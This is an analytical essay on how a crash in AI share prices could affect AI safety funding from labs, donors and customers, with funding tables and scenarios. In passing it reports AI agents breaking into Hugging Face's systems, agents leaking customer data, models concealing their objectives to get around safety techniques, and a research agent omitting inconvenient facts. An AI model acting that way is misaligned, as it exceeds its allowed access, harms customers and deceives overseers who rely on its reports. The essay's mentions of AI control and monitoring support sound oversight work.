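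Only Microsoft was cutting costs. OpenAI's safety team ran short of compute during a boom, when money was plentiful but chips were scarce. In February 2026, also during a boom, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Competition therefore seems to have damaged safety commitments at least as much as lack of money has. A crash that drove weaker laboratories out of business might reduce competitive pressure. But the survivors would have to win back customers and reassure lenders, and I would not expect their safety teams to do well in the first year.

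Few people outside management could insist on protecting those teams. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers whether Anthropic's scaling policy, customers, compute suppliers, public shareholders or the trust that appoints most of its board could make the company postpone a training run for safety's sake. It concludes that only the trust might still be able to. Mowshowitz doubts even the trust, which looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A shortage of money would also give more influence to investors and compute suppliers, who have the most to lose if expensive chips sit idle. Some critics in the effective altruism movement argue that these groups already force every frontier laboratory to maximize profit. That overstates the pressure on Anthropic, given its current reserves, but it is a fairly accurate description of a laboratory that has to raise money every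 quarter.

A laboratory that cut its staff would also rely more on its own models for safety research. Anthropic increasingly does this already, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warns investors that misaligned models, those pursuing aims their developers did not intend, could "undermine that work" or plant weaknesses in later models. It adds that newer models are better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline. In the first years of a slump, laboratories would have plenty of chips but few staff, so they would be tempted to automate safety research when fewer people were left to check it.

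### Donations and AI share prices

Universities and nonprofits do much of the safety work that AI laboratories do not control, and most of the money for it comes from a few donors. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor in Anthropic, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund gave $34 million to AI work that year, 86% of its total.

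| Funder | Recent giving | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than doubling in 2026 | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025; about $350 million in 2026 at the pace of the first half | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026, across all causes | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Its own funds, including for-profit investments in the same fields |
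| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million to AI in 2025; $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026, across all causes | Jaan Tallinn |

The digest's compiler was struck that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had supported the field for years, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in many new donors. The sums are also small compared with the laboratories' spending. Even if all outside funders gave a total of $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026, which is probably a generous estimate, Anthropic would spend that much on compute in about two weeks.

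Grants to safety nonprofits matter more than their size suggests because they pay for people who can criticize a laboratory without losing their jobs. Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organized the November statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

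Stan calls this kind of scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Anthropic's listing has strengthened the link. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of Anthropic stock meant for charity. The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and Anthropic matches those pledges with one or three shares for each share given. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, though the prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

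The next table shows what the three pools would be worth, in billions of dollars, at the closing price on November 23 and after an 80% fall, the size of crash that Chen has in mind.

| | At $87.64 a share | At $17.53 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 15 |
| Employees' pledges and company match | 70 | 14 |
| Founders' 80% pledge | 118 | 24 |
| Total | 262 | 53 |

Even the smaller total is more than thirty times the generous guess for this year's outside safety funding. But most of it will go to other causes. Anthropic has said the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI, and the founders have not chosen recipients. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) therefore treats the new wealth as a funnel that narrows as donors wait to sell, decide how much to give each year and choose among causes.

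Suppose holders could sell half of the first two pools within a few years, gave away a tenth of the proceeds each year and sent a tenth of those gifts to AI safety. Safety work would receive about $720 million a year at the November price and $144 million after the crash. These percentages are guesses, but whatever the true ones are, donations would fall in proportion to the share price unless donors sold before the crash.

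Most of them cannot sell yet. Employees face restrictions for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders for up to 365, although they may sell some shares earlier. Wider forecasts of AI philanthropy are also uncertain. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes, but his forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and OpenAI has not yet done so.

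Safety organizations have suddenly lost a large donor once before. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. FTX collapsed in November, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. The fund's staff resigned, promised grants did not arrive, and FTX's new managers asked charities to return money they had already received.

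Hiring made the loss worse. A participant in a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion recalled that funding for AI safety had perhaps doubled within months, and that many people had left well-paid jobs to start organizations. Funding then fell back to its earlier level, but with many more applicants, so good projects had a much harder time getting funded than before the boom. Other money was also short, because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and shares of its parent company, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022.

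Unlike the FTX collapse, a fall in Anthropic's shares would be visible from day to day, and charities that had received shares and sold them would keep the cash because no fraud would be involved. But it could be worse in one respect, because having several funders might not protect an organization. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Yet an organization with grants from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund, the OpenAI Foundation and a dozen Anthropic employees still depends on one industry. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so as not to profit personally, but the stake would still lose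 value if the shares fell.

When organizations hired might therefore matter more than how much AI wealth is left after a crash. An organization that grew slowly on 2025 grants could survive an 80% fall, but one that hired in early 2027 because it expected gifts that summer would be in the same position as the Future Fund's grantees in November 2022.

### Customers who pay for oversight

Companies that have had trouble with agents may pay for some safety work themselves. A company that pulled an agent after it leaked customer data, as many in Sinch's survey did, has good reason to buy monitoring and testing before it tries again. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts investment in AI safety companies at $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025. These figures are rough, because New Market Pitch sells market reports and a category like this can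 easily include ordinary security products. The typical deal halved in 2025, from about $18 million to $9 million, so a few large deals produced the growth.

This demand survives only if companies keep their agents. A furniture shop that takes its complaints agent offline after a leak and then brings it back will probably buy a filter that blocks other customers' addresses and a log of everything the agent does. A shop that goes back to web forms and fixed rules needs neither. The evidence that rollbacks are more common than cancellations is encouraging. But investment in these safety companies would probably fall sharply in a crash. A fall as steep as the one in venture capital after 2000 would cut the 2025 total to about $125 million.

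Some of the safeguards customers buy would also help with more capable systems. Limits on which files an agent can open, a rule that a person must approve large payments, and logs that the agent cannot edit all work the same way whether the agent is confused or hostile. The study of such measures, called AI control, aims to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. If thousands of companies pay for good permissions and logging software, laboratories and safety researchers get better tools than they would have built alone.

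Other products would help less. Reliability tests are usually designed to catch unintentional mistakes, which customers often reveal, for example by complaining about a wrong refund. When a research agent leaves out an inconvenient fact, as both agents did in Epoch AI's test, the customer is unlikely to complain. A model that conceals its aims would probably pass a test for mistakes that customers would report.

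The market also pays for too little safety, because the shop will spend on oversight only up to what the agent's mistakes cost the shop. If a more capable model helped someone attack a power grid, nearly all of the damage would fall on people who never bought anything from the shop or the laboratory. Insurance is the usual way to make a company pay for such risks in advance, but Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Commercial demand funds tools better than it funds preparation for rare disasters, so a field that lost its donors but kept its customers would shift towards tools.

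### More time, and whether the work still applies

A slowdown helps only if safety work done before and during it applies to the systems that eventually arrive. The opening writer in an Alignment Forum discussion of what a generative AI bubble would mean for alignment research argues roughly as follows.

1. If language models were a quick path to general AI, companies that sell them would justify the money invested in them.
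2. So if the investment turns out to be a bubble, language models are not that path.
3. Researchers then have more time, and can use language models as harmless tools for alignment research while they wait.
4. But people will remember that AI companies used talk of danger to attract investors, and will dismiss the danger as advertising.

The commenter who expected a burst bubble to reduce compute by at most a factor of three also disputed the premise that scaling had run out. The first writer gave the commenter's scenario of continued scaling about a 20% chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, which supports the commenter's view.

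The second step also has a weakness, because the bubble could burst even if language models are the path to general AI. In the opening writer's description of bubbles, AI can transform the economy while its developers fail to profit, because open models are at most about a year behind. Researchers who relaxed in that case would be making a serious mistake.

The effect on safety work depends on why funding falls. If higher interest rates or cheap competitors are the cause, laboratories will go on building the same kind of model a little more slowly, and existing safety research will keep its value. If language models hit a technical limit, researchers may get much more time, but laboratories will look for different methods, and some existing safety research will not apply to them.

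Some of the work would survive. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which charts the field's directions over time, finds that a line of research rarely ends outright. More often, another line absorbs it or it becomes less prominent. The chart counts items the project collected, so it is better evidence of the order in which directions appeared than of their size, and a direction can keep producing papers without being useful. Still, the pattern is plausible. Methods for testing whether a system behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored should apply to almost any capable system, but methods for reading the internal workings of one model design may not transfer to others.

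If half of today's safety work depended on current methods, and laboratories had a 20% chance of abandoning those methods, the expected loss would be 10% of the work. Even at a 50% chance, it would be 25%. A delay of several years could make up for that loss if somebody paid researchers to do safety work during it.

A slump might also change the law. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested passing rules, such as a requirement for official approval before a model's release, when the public has soured on AI and politicians no longer want to hear from its lobbyists. This conflicts with the prediction that people will dismiss the danger as advertising, though both could be partly true. In 2002, after investors lost money in the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed strict rules on company accounts but none on the companies' technology. An AI crash might similarly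 produce laws on disclosure to shareholders and on chip leases, but not on the testing of models.

### If donations fell by 70 percent

A hypothetical AI industry illustrates how these effects combine. Each year, laboratories spend $1.5 billion on safety, donors spend $1 billion, and customers and investors spend $0.5 billion. Capability investment is $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion goes to compute that the laboratories have already contracted for and $20 billion goes to researchers and data. Then AI shares crash, and donors cut their giving by 70%.

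| | Before | Only donations fall | Other funders cut back too | Compute contracts end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' safety work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Donors | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Customers and investors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All safety work | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Capability investment | 100 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Safety as a share of capability | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

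The fall in donations by itself lowers the ratio by about a quarter, because donors pay for only a third of the safety work. If laboratories spent 6 on safety instead of 1.5, the same fall would lower the ratio by only 9%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much laboratories spend on safety, a figure they could publish. Independent work loses 70% of its funding in either case.

Once laboratories and investors cut back as well, the ratio of safety to capability investment halves. Laboratories can dismiss safety researchers but must still pay for chips under contract, so capability investment falls by only 5%. Two years later the compute contracts end, capability investment halves, and the ratio returns almost to its old level, although nobody has restored any safety funding. The ratio in that year therefore doesn't show how far both kinds of investment have fallen.

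The count of work done before a milestone assumes that a crash immediately cuts safety spending from 3.0 to 1.4, while AI progresses at its old pace for two years and then at half that pace. Without a crash, spending stays at 3.0. The last column assumes that only donors return to full funding after two years.

| Milestone without a crash | Total safety spending before it, no crash | With a crash | With a crash, donors return after two years |
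|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 years away | 12.0 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 8 years away | 24.0 | 19.6 | 28.0 |

If a milestone is two years away, a crash takes more than half of safety researchers' funding and gives them no extra time. If the milestone is eight years away, the crash delays it to year 14, and if donors return, safety work receives more money in total than it would have without the crash. The table leaves out the growth in safety funding that many people expect, so it understates how much funding safety work would lose in a crash if that growth would otherwise have happened.

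It also treats a dollar of compute as equal to a dollar of salary. In a slump, laboratories might have spare chips and could lend them to outside researchers at little cost. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) already offers something similar, with up to $50,000 of credits for each project on the safety of open models. Credits can't cover salaries, so they would help university groups whose salaries are secure more than a nonprofit that had just lost its main grant.

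In the example, donors would need to replace $0.7 billion a year for two years, or $1.4 billion in total, to keep independent safety work at its old level until the compute contracts ran out. At the November price, that is about 1% of the stock that Anthropic and its employees have set aside for charity. Donors would need to hold the money in cash or government bonds before the crash, because AI shares would lose value in it.
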